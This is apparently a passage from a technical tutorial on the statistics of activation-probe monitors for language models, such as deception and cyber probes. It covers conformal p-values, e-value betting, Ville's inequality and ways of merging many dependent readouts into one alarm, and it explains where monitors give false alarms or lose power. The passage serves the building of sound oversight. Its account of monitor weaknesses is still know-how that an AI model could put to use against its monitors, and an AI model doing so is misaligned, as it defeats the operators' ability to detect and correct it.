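The operator computes every p-value from the same calibration scores, so the p-values are dependent even when the responses are independent. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) illustrates this by plotting the function from scores to p-values for two calibration sets. Each set gives a different step function, and the same function is then applied to every new response. If the calibration scores are low by chance, all later responses tend to get p-values that are too small.

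With 99 calibration responses, the smallest p-value is 0.01. Two new normal responses both get 0.01 when they are the two highest of all 101 scores, which has probability $2/(101 \times 100)$, or 1 in 5,050. If their p-values were independent, the probability would be 1 in 10,000. Five normal responses in a row all get 0.01 about 109 times as often as independence would imply. An operator who treats such a run as five independent pieces of evidence will badly overstate the case for an alarm.

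Some methods for combining p-values are no longer valid as a result. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (2021) proves that the dependence invalidates Fisher's combination test, which multiplies p-values and compares the product with its distribution under independence. Adjusting the critical value makes the test valid again. Other methods remain valid because the dependence is positive, meaning roughly that a small p-value for one response makes small p-values for the others more likely. One of these is the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, a standard way to control the false discovery rate, as *Collective Outlier Detection and Enumeration with Conformalized Closed Testing* (2023) explains.

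These results apply when one readout scores many responses, but they do not cover one response scored by 96 readouts. The 96 p-values would be dependent even if each readout had its own calibration set, because the readouts are correlated, and the correlation need not be positive. A method for merging evidence across readouts therefore has to work under any dependence or estimate the dependence from data.

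For successive responses, *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* adjusts the p-values so that, with high probability, they are valid for the operator's particular calibration set. Once that set is fixed, independent responses give independent p-values, and methods that assume independence become usable again. This approach is more general than the certified threshold, which applies the same idea to a single cutoff.

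### Building an e-value

P-values are awkward for a monitor that keeps collecting evidence, because multiplying them does not produce another p-value. E-values are easier to combine by multiplication, but they must first be constructed. There are three ways to do this, and the choice depends on how much is known about normal scores.

The *likelihood ratio* requires the most knowledge. If $f_0$ is the probability density of the scores on normal traffic and $f_1$ is their density under some suspected change, the e-value of a score $x$ is $f_1(x)/f_0(x)$. Its mean on normal traffic is exactly one:

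$$\int \frac{f_1(x)}{f_0(x)}\, f_0(x)\,dx = \int f_1(x)\,dx = 1$$

Suppose an engineer rescales a probe's scores so that they follow a standard normal distribution on normal traffic, and an attack would raise their mean by 1. The likelihood ratio for a score $x$ is then $\exp(x - 1/2)$, so a score of 2 gives an e-value of 4.5 and a score of 0 gives 0.61.

The suspected change $f_1$ can be a guess, because the integral equals one for any density. A bad guess reduces power but doesn't cause false alarms. Ramdas and Wang simulated 500 observations whose true mean was 0.3 instead of the null value of 0. Evidence grew more slowly when they bet on a mean of 0.1 than when they bet on 0.3. When they re-estimated the mean before each bet from the earlier observations, the evidence eventually grew as fast as if they had known the true mean. An error in $f_0$ is more serious, and nobody knows the exact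 density of an activation score on normal traffic.

A *threshold bet* needs only one number, the probability $q$ that a normal response exceeds some threshold. Let $I$ be 1 if the response exceeds it and 0 otherwise. The e-value is

$$e = 1 + \lambda(I - q), \qquad 0 \le \lambda \le 1/q$$

The average of $I - q$ on normal traffic is zero, so the average of $e$ is one. If normal responses exceed the threshold less often than $q$, the average is below one and the bet is still fair. The value of $\lambda$ sets how much Skeptic risks. The largest value, $\lambda = 1/q$, gives the all-or-nothing ticket, which at $q = 5\%$ pays 20 dollars if the response exceeds the threshold and nothing if it doesn't. With a smaller $\lambda$, Skeptic keeps some of the money after a loss.

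If Skeptic expects the rate to rise from $q$ to $q_1$, wealth grows fastest with $\lambda = (q_1 - q)/(q(1-q))$. For a rise from 5% to 40%, $\lambda$ is about 7.4. The bet then pays $0.40/0.05 = 8$ dollars when the response exceeds the threshold and $0.60/0.95 = 0.63$ dollars when it doesn't. These payoffs are also the likelihood ratios for the two outcomes.

Sometimes $q$ is known only to lie in a range, so the bet must be fair for every value in that range. Kurečka, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models*, give the example of an agent whose move to the right succeeds with a probability between 0.65 and 0.85. A bet that pays 1.1 on success and 0.4 on failure is fair because its mean is at most $0.85 \times 1.1 + 0.15 \times 0.4 = 0.995$.

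A *calibrator* converts an existing p-value into an e-value. One choice is

$$e = \frac{1}{2\sqrt{p}}$$

which works because the area under this curve between 0 and 1 is exactly one. A p-value of 0.01 becomes an e-value of 5, and 0.0001 becomes 50. The more obvious conversion, $1/p$, is not fair, because its mean under the null hypothesis is infinite when $p$ is uniform. Ramdas and Wang advise against converting back and forth. The reciprocal of an e-value is a valid p-value, so 0.01 turns into 5 and then into 0.2, and most of the evidence is gone.

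Because conformal p-values have limited resolution, the largest e-value this calibrator can give with $n$ calibration responses is $\sqrt{n+1}/2$, which is about 16 for 999 responses and 49 for 9,599. Reaching an e-value of 100 from a single response would take 39,999 calibration responses, so an operator with fewer has to accumulate evidence over several responses.

For nonnegative scores such as anomaly distances, a shortcut is to divide the new score by the average of all $n+1$ scores, including the new one. Ramdas and Wang call the result the soft-rank e-value. If 99 calibration distances average 10 and the new distance is 40, the overall average is 10.3 and the e-value is 3.9. Exchangeability is again enough to make this fair, because the new score then equals the overall average in expectation. For testing a single response, the conformal p-value is always at least as strong, so the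 soft-rank e-value is useful only when the operator wants to combine e-values later.

### Multiplying e-values over time

Skeptic reinvests everything in each new bet, as in Li's experiment. After $t$ responses with e-values $e_1, \dots, e_t$, the initial dollar is worth $W_t = e_1 e_2 \cdots e_t$. The monitor raises an alarm when $W_t$ reaches $1/\alpha$, which is 100 dollars for $\alpha = 1\%$. Here is an invented run using the threshold bet that pays 8 or 0.63.

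| Response | Exceeds the threshold? | Payoff per dollar | Wealth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| 2 | yes | 8 | 5.05 |
| 3 | no | 0.63 | 3.19 |
| 4 | no | 0.63 | 2.02 |
| 5 | yes | 8 | 16.1 |
| 6 | yes | 8 | 129 |

The alarm comes at the sixth response. If 40% of responses exceed the threshold, reaching 100 dollars typically takes eight or nine responses. On normal traffic, Skeptic's wealth usually shrinks by about 28% per response, although its average stays at one dollar because of rare lucky runs. A long normal period therefore leaves Skeptic almost bankrupt. After 100 normal responses, the same shift would take nearly 70 responses to detect. E-detectors avoid this delay by opening new bets over time.

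A bet tuned to a large shift can miss a small one. If the true rate rises only from 5% to 10%, the bet above still loses money in the long run, because it breaks even at about 18%. Skeptic can hedge by putting half a dollar on it and half on a gentler bet that pays 2 or 0.95. Polson, Sokolov and Zantedeschi (2026), in *Bayes, E-values, and Testing*, confirm that a weighted average of such wealth processes has the same false-alarm guarantee. The hedge leaves Skeptic with at least half the wealth that putting the whole dollar on the better bet would have produced.

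The guarantee depends on one condition. On normal traffic, every bet must be fair given everything that has already happened:

$$E[e_t \mid \mathcal{F}_{t-1}] \le 1$$

Here $\mathcal{F}_{t-1}$ is the *joint history*, the past of all streams. The past of one stream is not enough when several readouts feed one monitor. Suppose a deception probe exceeds its threshold on 5% of normal responses overall, but on 30% of those that come after the cyber probe fires, because some users are writing novels about hackers. Skeptic could bet on the deception probe only after the cyber probe fires. That bet would return an average of $0.30 \times 8 + 0.70 \times 0.63 = 2.84$ dollars per dollar, even though every response is normal.

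When the condition holds, expected wealth never rises:

$$E[W_t \mid \mathcal{F}_{t-1}] = W_{t-1}\,E[e_t \mid \mathcal{F}_{t-1}] \le W_{t-1}$$

A nonnegative process with this property is called a supermartingale. Ville's inequality follows from it in a few steps. Let Skeptic stop betting as soon as wealth reaches $c$ dollars, or after $T$ responses if it never does. Declining to bet is also fair, so the expected final wealth is at most 1. Whenever wealth reached $c$, Skeptic ends with at least $c$ dollars, and otherwise with at least zero. Therefore

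$$1 \ge E[\text{final wealth}] \ge c \cdot P(\text{wealth reaches } c \text{ by time } T)$$

and the probability is at most $1/c$. The bound is the same for every $T$, so it also holds for a monitor that runs forever.

### Keeping the bets fair

The condition on the joint history means that we cannot compute conformal p-values from one fixed calibration set, convert each to an e-value and multiply the results. Each e-value has a mean of at most one on its own, but the mean of their product can be larger. Suppose there are 99 calibration responses, and a ticket pays 100 dollars when $p = 0.01$ and nothing otherwise. Two tickets in a row both win with probability 1 in 5,050, so their product averages $10{,}000/5{,}050 = 1.98$ dollars. The product of five averages about 109 dollars. After a few wins, Skeptic can infer that the calibration scores were probably too low and exploit the error in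 every later bet.

Using an estimated $q$ in the threshold bet creates the same problem. Suppose an operator sets $q = 5\%$ from 200 calibration responses without certifying it, and the true rate is 8%. Skeptic's gentler bet, which pays 2 or 0.95, makes money in the long run whenever the true rate is above about 7.2%, so it is certain to raise a false alarm eventually.

One solution is to certify the threshold first. Suppose we have 95% confidence that normal responses exceed it at most 5% of the time, and later normal responses are independent of one another. Then the bets are fair except with probability at most 5%. Setting the alarm at 100 dollars adds at most 1%, so the total probability of ever raising a false alarm is at most $5\% + 1\% = 6\%$. This argument fails if one user's responses arrive in clusters, because the chance of exceeding the threshold then depends on the past.

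Farran instead ranks each new score only against the scores before it, so the reference set grows over time. Under exchangeability, the order of the earlier scores doesn't help predict where the next one will rank, so the successive ranks are independent and bets on them stay fair given the past ranks. This approach needs no separate calibration set, but the changed scores gradually enter the reference set and begin to look normal. Farran notes that detection must come before the signal fades. The bets are also fair only relative to the past ranks of that one stream. Skeptic could gain an advantage by knowing the raw scores or the past of other readouts, so the method doesn't automatically extend to a monitor with many readouts.

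Token-by-token bets are possible when the randomness comes from a known source. *Online LLM watermark detection via e-processes* (Su, Wang and Zhao, 2026) tests whether a text contains a watermark, a hidden pattern created by letting random numbers generated from a secret key influence the choice of tokens. A person writing without the key produces tokens that are independent of those numbers. In one common scheme, the test statistic is then uniform between 0 and 1 at every token, no matter what came before, so the condition on the history holds by design. Activation scores have no such key, and they depend strongly on the preceding text.

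### A monitor that alarmed on healthy text

Ettifouri, Belfatmi and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrated e-CUSUM Decoding for Quantized Reasoning Models*, examined a monitor that looked mathematically sound and still failed. They wanted to catch small reasoning models going wrong in the middle of an answer, especially by repeating themselves. Their starting point was the log-probability of each chosen token, $\log p(w_t)$. Its expected value is minus the entropy $H_t$ of the model's prediction, so the difference

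$$D_t = \log p(w_t) + H_t$$

has mean zero at every token, given all the text so far. The running sum of these differences is a martingale, a process whose expected next value equals its current value. The monitor raised an alarm when the sum left a band given by the Azuma–Hoeffding inequality, which limits how far a sum of mean-zero steps of bounded size is likely to stray.

The group tested the monitor on 100 synthetic token streams for each of four kinds of behaviour. The monitor raised an alarm on 63% of the healthy streams but only 42% of the streams that imitated a confident repetition loop.

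The mean-zero assumption is not at fault, because it holds whenever the model samples from its own probabilities, including during a loop. A looping model gives the next token a probability close to one, so both the log-probability and the entropy are close to zero, and $D_t$ barely changes. The monitor's null hypothesis is that tokens follow the model's own predictions. This is true whether the text is good or useless, so no valid test of that hypothesis can reliably detect loops. Ettifouri's group attributes the 42% to random wandering of the sum.

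The false alarms on healthy streams have another cause. The group points out that the monitor checked the band repeatedly during generation, but the inequality, as the monitor used it, covers only one check at a length fixed in advance. Repeated checks probably don't explain all of the 63%. Pocock's figure for the chance of at least one false alarm in 1,000 looks at accumulating normal data, each at an exact 5% level, is 53%, and Azuma–Hoeffding bands are usually wider than exact ones. The band may have been too narrow even for a single check, for instance because rare tokens produced larger steps than it allowed for. The experiment did not separate these causes.

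The group's replacement monitor uses a score $a_t$ between 0 and 1 that combines repeated phrases with unusual rises in entropy. Its bets have the same form as a threshold bet, $1 + \lambda(a_t - \mu_0)$, where $\mu_0$ is supposed to be an upper limit on the average healthy score given the history. The monitor raised no alarms on healthy text and caught every loop on the synthetic streams.

Calibration was harder on real text. The group ran a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 100 grade-school mathematics problems and first set $\mu_0$ to 0.15, although the average score on healthy answers was 0.23. Skeptic's wealth therefore grew on healthy text, and the monitor fired on 93 to 95% of all answers. Raising $\mu_0$ to 0.41, the 90th percentile of healthy token scores, lowered the false-alarm rate to about 20%, still four times the intended 5%.

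Two departures from the theory could explain the gap. One is that the group calibrated $\mu_0$ on pooled healthy tokens, while a fair bet requires that limit to hold after every possible history. Mathematical answers often restate an equation, which keeps the repetition part of the score high for many tokens. If the score stays at 0.6 and $\lambda$ is 0.5, each token multiplies wealth by 1.095, so 34 such tokens turn 1 dollar into more than 20, the threshold for a 5% false-alarm limit.

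The other problem is that the monitor resets wealth to 1 dollar whenever it falls below that, so that it can react quickly to a late change. Ville's inequality doesn't apply when wealth is topped up after losses. The group acknowledges both problems and treats the 20% as a measured rate with no guarantee. It also says calibration and test answers still need to be separated more strictly, so the rate on new answers could be higher.

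A certified threshold would be a simple fix, although the group did not try it. An engineer could run the same detector on at least 59 independent healthy answers, record its highest value on each, and set the alarm threshold at the largest of these. The false-alarm rate per answer would then be at most 5% with 95% confidence, even though the running statistic is not an e-process. The monitor could still raise an alarm in the middle of an answer, because the answer's highest value exceeds the threshold as soon as any value does.

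## Combining many readouts into one alarm

Operators who only need to know whether anything has changed can merge the p-values of all readouts into one number and raise an alarm when it is 0.01 or less. An alarm rejects the global null, the hypothesis that every readout is behaving normally. If the merged number is a valid p-value, at most 1% of normal responses trigger the alarm, no matter how many readouts are monitored. But the merging rules most sensitive to many small p-values assume that readouts err independently, which is false for neighbouring layers.

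Suppose eight readouts give one response the p-values 0.004, 0.02, 0.03, 0.20, 0.35, 0.50, 0.60 and 0.80. The table shows the result of merging them by each standard rule. $K$ is the number of readouts, $p_{(i)}$ is the $i$-th smallest p-value, and $z_i$ is the value that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability $p_i$.

| Rule | Formula | Dependence it tolerates | Signal it detects best | Result |
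|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bonferroni | $K p_{(1)}$ | any | one strong tap | 0.032 |
| Simes | smallest of $K p_{(i)}/i$ | independence and many positive kinds | one or several strong taps | 0.032 |
| Fisher | $-2\sum \ln p_i$, compared with $\chi^2_{2K}$ | independence | many weak taps | 0.005 |
| Stouffer | $\sum z_i/\sqrt{K}$, compared with a standard normal | independence | many weak taps | 0.009 |
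| Twice the mean | $2\sum p_i/K$ | any | nearly all taps at once | 0.63 |
| Scaled geometric mean | $e\,(p_1 \cdots p_K)^{1/K}$ | any | many similar taps | 0.32 |
| Harmonic mean | $K/\sum (1/p_i)$ | approximate, at small levels | a few strong taps | 0.023 |
| Scaled harmonic mean | $e \ln K$ times the harmonic mean | any | a few strong taps | 0.13 |
| Cauchy | $\frac12 - \frac1\pi \arctan\big(\frac1K \sum \tan(\pi(\frac12 - p_i))\big)$ | approximate, at small levels | a few strong taps | 0.024 |
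| Mean of e-values | $\frac1K \sum e_i$ with $e_i = 1/(2\sqrt{p_i})$ | any | a few very strong taps | e-value of 2.3 |

At a 1% limit, only Fisher and Stouffer raise an alarm. At 5%, Bonferroni, Simes, the unscaled harmonic mean and Cauchy do so too.

### When one tap carries the signal

Bonferroni's rule uses only the smallest p-value, so the other seven could all be 0.9 and the result would still be 0.032. The rule is valid however the readouts depend on each other, because the chance of at least one false alarm never exceeds the sum of the individual false-alarm rates.

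Simes's rule uses all the p-values, not just the smallest. It raises an alarm if the smallest is at most $\alpha/K$, or the second smallest is at most $2\alpha/K$, and so on up to the largest, which must be at most $\alpha$. If all eight p-values were 0.03, Bonferroni would give a combined p-value of 0.24 and Simes would give 0.03.

The Simes result is never larger than Bonferroni's, but it isn't valid under every kind of dependence. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2020) explain in *Trade-off between validity and efficiency of merging p-values under arbitrary dependence* that it is valid for jointly normal scores with no negative correlations. In their simulations with 50 and 200 tests that met this condition, its false-alarm rate stayed at the intended 1% at every strength of correlation. The condition fails if, for example, a deception probe tends to score low when a cyber probe misfires. Hommel's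 rule is valid under any dependence because it multiplies the Simes result by $1 + \frac12 + \dots + \frac1K$. For eight readouts the factor is 2.72 and the adjusted result is 0.087. For 96 readouts the factor is 5.15, so a Simes alarm set at 1% can fire on at most about 5.1% of normal responses, even under the worst dependence.

For the eight p-values in the example, no rule that treats all readouts alike and stays valid however they depend on each other can give a smaller combined p-value than Bonferroni. *Admissible ways of merging p-values under arbitrary dependence* (Vovk, Wang and Wang, 2020) proves that such a rule can never give less than the Simes value, which here equals the Bonferroni value of 0.032.

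Their proof considers a case where, on 3.2% of normal responses, the eight readouts get the p-values 0.004, 0.008, 0.012 and so on up to 0.032, in random order. On all other normal responses, every readout gets 1. Each readout's p-value is valid, because it is at most 0.004 on 0.4% of responses, at most 0.008 on 0.8%, and so on. A rule that merged these values into a number below 0.032 would not give a valid p-value, since the pattern occurs on 3.2% of normal responses. When both sets are sorted, each p-value in the example is at least as large as the matching one here, so the rule can't merge those into a number below 0.032 either.

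### When many taps each carry a little

Fisher's rule adds the logarithms of the p-values and multiplies the sum by −2, so several moderately small values can make up for the lack of a tiny one. The eight p-values give 34.05. If the readouts are independent and normal, this statistic follows a chi-squared distribution with 16 degrees of freedom and is at least that large only 0.5% of the time. Stouffer's rule converts each p-value to a normal score, adds the scores, and divides by the square root of their number. The eight scores total 6.72, and dividing by $\sqrt{8}$ gives 2.38, which a standard normal variable exceeds 0.9% of the time.

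When readouts are independent, the rule for combining them strongly affects which changes the monitor can detect. For example, a monitor might have 96 readouts with normally distributed scores and a 1% limit on false alarms. If one readout shifts by 4 standard deviations, Bonferroni detects the change about 61% of the time and Stouffer 3%. If all 96 shift by half a standard deviation, Bonferroni detects it 6% of the time and Stouffer more than 99%.

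Fisher's rule assumes that the p-values are independent, and neighbouring layers violate that assumption. In the eight-readout example, suppose that the three smallest p-values came from adjacent layers reacting to the same odd paragraph. Fisher's rule would treat them as three independent pieces of evidence. If we keep only one of the three and apply the rule to the six p-values that remain, the combined p-value is between 0.08 and 0.23, depending on which one we keep. An engineer could also make the evidence look stronger by monitoring more layers. If each of the eight readouts appeared twelve times, for a total of 96, the combined p-value would fall below one in a trillion, although the copies add no information.

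Even modest correlation greatly raises the false-alarm rate when there are many readouts. With 96 readouts and a correlation of 0.1 between every pair, a Stouffer alarm set at 1% fires on about 24% of normal responses. At a correlation of 0.5, it fires on 37%. If the scores are jointly normal and the correlation $\rho$ is known, an engineer can correct the rule by dividing the sum by $\sqrt{K + K(K-1)\rho}$ instead of $\sqrt{K}$. For the eight p-values and $\rho = 0.5$, this raises the combined p-value from 0.009 to 0.13. The corrected rule loses most of its power to detect weak signals. At $\rho = 0.5$, it detects the half-deviation shift in all 96 readouts only about 5% of the time.

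Vovk and colleagues also point out that a test that assumes independence checks two claims at once, that nothing has changed and that the readouts are independent. An alarm may therefore mean only that the readouts are dependent, as they always are when they come from layers of one transformer.

Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Out-of-Distribution Detection with Multitesting-based Layer-wise Feature Fusion*, apply Fisher's rule, among others, to the layers of image classifiers, though they note that the layers may be highly correlated. Bergamin, Mattei and colleagues (2022), in *Model-agnostic out-of-distribution detection using combined statistical tests*, apply it to two anomaly scores and state that they assume independence. In both cases, Fisher's sum may still rank inputs well, with larger sums for stranger inputs, but the chi-squared distribution may not give an accurate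 false-alarm rate.

### Averages of p-values

The plain average of several p-values isn't a valid p-value. Suppose that on 10% of normal responses the first of two readouts has a p-value spread evenly between 0 and 0.10, and the second has 0.10 minus the first. On the other 90%, both have the same value, spread evenly between 0.10 and 1. Each readout is valid on its own, but their average is 0.05 or less on 10% of normal responses, and a valid p-value can be that low on at most 5%. Doubling the average corrects this. Vovk and Wang (2012), in *Combining p-values via averaging*, credit Ludger Rüschendorf with proving that twice the average is valid however the p-values depend on one another, and that no smaller factor is enough in general.

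Twice the mean p-value works well for detecting a change that affects almost every readout. In the example it gives 0.63, because the five larger p-values outweigh the three small ones. If one readout had a p-value of zero and the other seven averaged 0.5, the result would still be 0.875.

*Testing with p\*-values* (2020) describes a way to recover some power. The ordinary test raises an alarm when the mean p-value is at most $\alpha/2$. The alternative compares the mean with a limit drawn uniformly at random between 0 and $2\alpha$ for each test, which is looser than $\alpha/2$ three times out of four. The overall false-alarm rate is still at most $\alpha$, but the same response might set off an alarm on one run and not on the next, which would be hard to explain to a user whose request the system had refused.

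The geometric and harmonic means give small p-values more influence than the arithmetic mean does. Vovk and Wang show that $e \approx 2.72$ times the geometric mean is a valid p-value under any dependence, and so is $e \ln K$ times the harmonic mean of $K > 2$ p-values. For 50 or more readouts, multiplying the harmonic mean by $1.7 \ln K$ is enough, which is a factor of about 7.8 for 96 readouts.

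The harmonic mean is close to the Cauchy rule, which converts each p-value to a number that is very large when the p-value is near zero, then averages these numbers. A p-value of 0.004 becomes 79.6, 0.02 becomes 15.9 and 0.50 becomes 0. If the p-values are uniform, each converted number follows a Cauchy distribution, whose tails are so heavy that averaging doesn't narrow it. The average therefore has the same distribution whether the readouts are independent or identical, and the rule needs no correction in either case. Chen and colleagues report that between those extremes, the false-alarm rate approaches the intended rate as the intended rate becomes very small, provided that each pair of readouts has jointly normal scores. In their simulations, the false-alarm rate could still be too high when the intended rate was 1%.

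When the p-values come from ranks, the Cauchy rule can miss real evidence, because a p-value near 1 becomes a large negative number that can cancel it. Changing the last p-value in the example from 0.80 to 0.996 raises the result from 0.024 to 0.09. A conformal p-value is exactly 1 when the new score is lower than every calibration score. The converted number is then minus infinity, so the merged p-value is 1 regardless of the other readouts. With 999 calibration responses and 96 independent readouts, this would happen on about 9% of normal responses. Stouffer's rule fails in the same way. The harmonic mean doesn't, because a large p-value adds only a little to the sum of $1/p_i$.

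The next table compares the risks of wrongly assuming that readouts are independent. It is derived from the thresholds that Chen and colleagues calculate for 100 tests, with each rule set to a false-alarm rate of 1% on independent readouts.

| Rule | Independent readouts | Identical readouts | Worst possible dependence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bonferroni | 1% | 0.01% | 1% |
| Simes | 1% | 1% | 5.2% |
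| Cauchy | 1% | 1% | 7.5% |
| Fisher | 1% | 29% | 78% |

Bonferroni's protection against false alarms makes it less sensitive when readouts overlap. With identical readouts, it raises only a hundredth of the false alarms the operator allowed and misses changes that a looser threshold would catch. Simes and Cauchy don't lose sensitivity in that case, but their worst-case false alarm rates are five to eight times the target.

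The same group applied the rules to 3,170 p-values from a study of gene activity in two kinds of tumour, repeatedly removing the smallest until the merged p-value rose above 0.05. Fisher's rule stayed significant until about 400 were removed, the harmonic mean until 110, Cauchy until 70 and Simes until 20. Every rule that was valid under every form of dependence lost significance after one or two removals. A single set of p-values is not enough to tell how much of that difference is real signal. This is easier to judge with an activation monitor, because we can measure how its readouts vary together on thousands of normal responses.

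Vovk and Wang also simulated tests that all had the same true shift. Bonferroni had the most power when the tests were nearly independent, and the arithmetic and geometric means did better when the tests used largely the same data. Probes for one concept at neighbouring layers are more like the tests that shared data. Probes for different concepts may be more like the nearly independent tests, but a change may reach only one of these probes, and the simulations didn't cover that case.

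### Averaging and multiplying e-values

The mean of several e-values is also an e-value, however they depend on one another. In betting terms, Skeptic divides one dollar equally among eight tickets. Each ticket returns at most its price on average, so the eight return at most one dollar on average, even if they always win and lose together.

Multiplying e-values is riskier. Suppose two probes at neighbouring layers always fire together, on 5% of normal responses, and each probe's e-value is the payout of a 1-dollar ticket that pays 20 dollars when the probe fires. The product pays 400 dollars on 5% of normal responses, an average of 20 dollars for a 1-dollar bet. Multiplication is fair if the e-values are independent, or if each bet is fair given all earlier results. The second condition can hold for successive responses, but it usually fails for several readouts of the same response.

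Vladimir Vovk and Ruodu Wang proved that if a rule treats all readouts alike and is valid under every dependence between them, then whenever it gives a result above 1, the mean of the e-values is at least as large. Ramdas and Wang give the proof, which is easy to follow with three e-values of 8, 2 and 2, whose mean is 4. If a rule merged them into 6, we could assign the values 8, 2 and 2 to the readouts in random order with probability 1/4, and give all three zero otherwise. Each readout's e-value would average $4 \times 1/4 = 1$, so it would be valid. But the merged value would average at least $6 \times 1/4 = 1.5$, which is above 1, so the rule isn't valid.

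Ramdas and Wang extend the result to rules that treat readouts differently. A rule is *admissible* if no other valid rule gives results that are always at least as large and sometimes larger. The admissible rules are exactly the weighted means, where some of the weight may go to the constant 1, which corresponds to not betting part of the dollar. The theorem doesn't guarantee that the mean has much power or rule out a better method for an engineer who knows something about the dependence between readouts.

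On a single response, the mean has little power when the e-values come from the calibrator $1/(2\sqrt{p})$. The eight p-values become e-values between 0.56 and 7.9, with a mean of 2.3. The mean would have to reach 100 for a 1% false-alarm limit, or 20 for a 5% limit. If the eight readouts were independent, their e-values could be multiplied, but the product is 19.5, just short of 20. With 96 readouts of which only one has changed, the mean reaches 100 only if that readout's e-value is about 9,500, which requires a p-value of about 3 in a billion. At the same 1% limit, Bonferroni requires a p-value of only about 1 in 10,000.

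The weakness comes from the choice of bet. Suppose each of the 96 readouts instead has a ticket that pays 9,600 dollars if its p-value is at most 1/9,600 and nothing otherwise. The mean payout reaches 100 as soon as one ticket wins, which is exactly when Bonferroni raises an alarm at 1%. More generally, Vovk and colleagues prove that, at any fixed limit, every admissible rule for merging p-values under arbitrary dependence amounts to averaging some set of e-values made from those p-values.

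Such all-or-nothing tickets are useless for a monitor that reinvests its winnings, because the first uneventful response reduces its wealth to zero. With the less extreme e-values, wealth can accumulate. If every later response also gave a mean of 2.3, and every bet were fair given the joint history, wealth would pass 100 dollars at the sixth response. Chen and colleagues recommend e-values for anyone who wants to keep adding tests and choose when to stop, because the merging rules for p-values don't allow this.

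An operator who does both must choose whether to average or multiply first. Suppose one of 96 readouts has changed, its bets double Skeptic's money on every response, and the other bets neither win nor lose. Averaging the payoffs on each response and then multiplying gives growth of about 1% per response, so reaching 100 dollars takes 445 responses. Multiplying each readout's payoffs separately and then averaging the 96 totals takes 14 responses. Both orders are valid as long as each bet is fair given the past of all readouts. Averaging first does better only when many readouts gain a little at the same time, or when different ones gain on different responses.

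### Calibrating the combined score itself

An operator can set the threshold on the combined score directly from normal traffic, which already reflects how the readouts depend on each other. The operator first uses one set of normal responses to put all the readouts on a common scale. The operator then takes a second, independent set, records the most extreme of the 96 readings for each response, and sets the threshold at the most extreme value recorded. The monitor raises an alarm only when a new response's most extreme reading exceeds that threshold. Each response supplies a single number, so certification works as it does for one readout, and 299 normal responses in the second set are enough to limit the false-alarm rate to 1% with 95% confidence.

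Şenol (2026), in *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning*, uses the same calculation to check a finished monitor. With only 12 normal streams per model, even zero false alarms would be consistent with a true false-alarm rate of up to 22%, at 95% confidence.

Certifying 96 separate thresholds that split the same 1% false-alarm rate would take 28,758 responses. Calibrating the maximum takes about a hundredth as many because it certifies only one threshold. Taking the maximum over tokens as well reduces all 48,000 scores of a 500-token reply to one number.

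The smaller requirement doesn't guarantee more sensitive thresholds. Bonferroni lets each of the 96 readouts fire on 0.0104% of normal responses. The calibrated threshold is set by the most extreme reading among 299 responses. If the readouts were independent, a single readout would typically reach that level on only about 0.0035% of normal responses, so the calibrated threshold would be stricter than Bonferroni's. If the readouts moved together in three blocks of 32, the figure would be about 0.11%, roughly eleven times Bonferroni's rate. The method gains the most sensitivity when readouts overlap heavily, which is likely for probes at neighbouring layers.

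Ranks make a poor common scale here. With 999 responses in the first set, the smallest possible p-value is 0.001. About 9% of normal responses would reach it on at least one of 96 independent readouts, so the 299 responses in the second set would almost certainly include some that do. The threshold would then be 0.001, and the monitor would never raise an alarm because no p-value can fall below that.

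Engineers can avoid this by subtracting each readout's normal mean and dividing by its standard deviation, which gives a scale with no upper limit. The scale doesn't have to produce correct p-values, because the second set determines the false-alarm rate, but it does affect power. If one anomaly distance occasionally jumps to 15 standard deviations on harmless text, it will set the threshold for all 96 readouts, and a probe that rises by 6 won't trigger the alarm. Scaling each readout according to its own upper tail would treat them more evenly.

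The same procedure corrects any of the merging rules. An engineer who prefers Fisher's sum can compute it on 999 normal responses instead of relying on the chi-squared distribution. If 40 of them have a sum of at least 34.05, the combined p-value in the example is $(40 + 1)/1{,}000 = 0.041$, not the 0.005 given by the chi-squared distribution. The choice between a sum and a maximum then depends only on whether the operator expects many weak signals or one strong one.

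Peter Westfall and Stanley Young developed a closely related method for experiments with many measurements on each subject. It shuffles the labels of the treated and untreated subjects to see what chance alone produces, but keeps each subject's measurements together to preserve the dependence between them. It recomputes the smallest p-value after every shuffle and compares these values with the smallest p-value from the real data. Şenol similarly shuffled reply-quality scores such as consistency. He set the detectors' thresholds on 2,000 shuffled streams, with a 5% limit on the family-wise error, and checked them on 2,000 others. A monitor with plenty of normal traffic doesn't need shuffling, because it can measure the maximum on real responses.

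Unlike Bonferroni, the calibrated threshold needs a new calibration whenever a readout is added or removed, and it relies on the dependence between readouts staying the same. If a model update makes two groups of probes misfire on different responses instead of the same ones, the maximum exceeds its threshold more often, even though each readout alone behaves as before.

The other limit is that the guarantee applies only when no readout has changed. It limits how often the monitor fires on normal responses, but not the chance of flagging an unchanged readout when another one has changed. Westfall and Young extended their method to individual measurements by assuming that the unaffected ones keep the same joint behaviour whether or not the others change. That assumption is doubtful inside a transformer, where a shift at layer 20 passes into every later layer and may alter how the remaining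 readouts vary together. Identifying which readouts changed therefore needs a further procedure.

### Weights and duplicate taps

Most merging rules can use weights, which helps when operators have reason to trust some readouts more than others, as they often do. In a weighted Bonferroni rule, readout $i$ fires when $p_i \le w_i \alpha$, where the weights add up to one. Suppose that 8 of the 96 readouts did well on past attacks and together receive half the weight. At a 1% overall limit, each of the eight has a threshold of 0.0625%, six times the equal share of 0.0104%. The threshold for each of the other 88 drops to 0.0057%, a little more than half the equal share. This weighting gives the monitor much more power at the eight readouts if they are in fact the best ones, and the loss of power at the others is modest if they are not.

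Vovk and Wang show that a weighted mean of p-values must still be multiplied by 2 to be a valid p-value if no weight exceeds one half. If the largest weight $w$ is greater than one half, the factor falls to $1/w$. When one readout has 80% of the weight, for example, the factor is 1.25, and the rule is close to using that readout alone. Weighted means of e-values need no correction.

The operator has to choose the weights before seeing the response. Moving all the weight to the smallest p-value afterwards would be the same as using no correction. The operator can learn the weights from old attacks or from a separate set of normal traffic. If the operator calibrates the combined score, they must choose the weights before collecting the 299 calibration responses.

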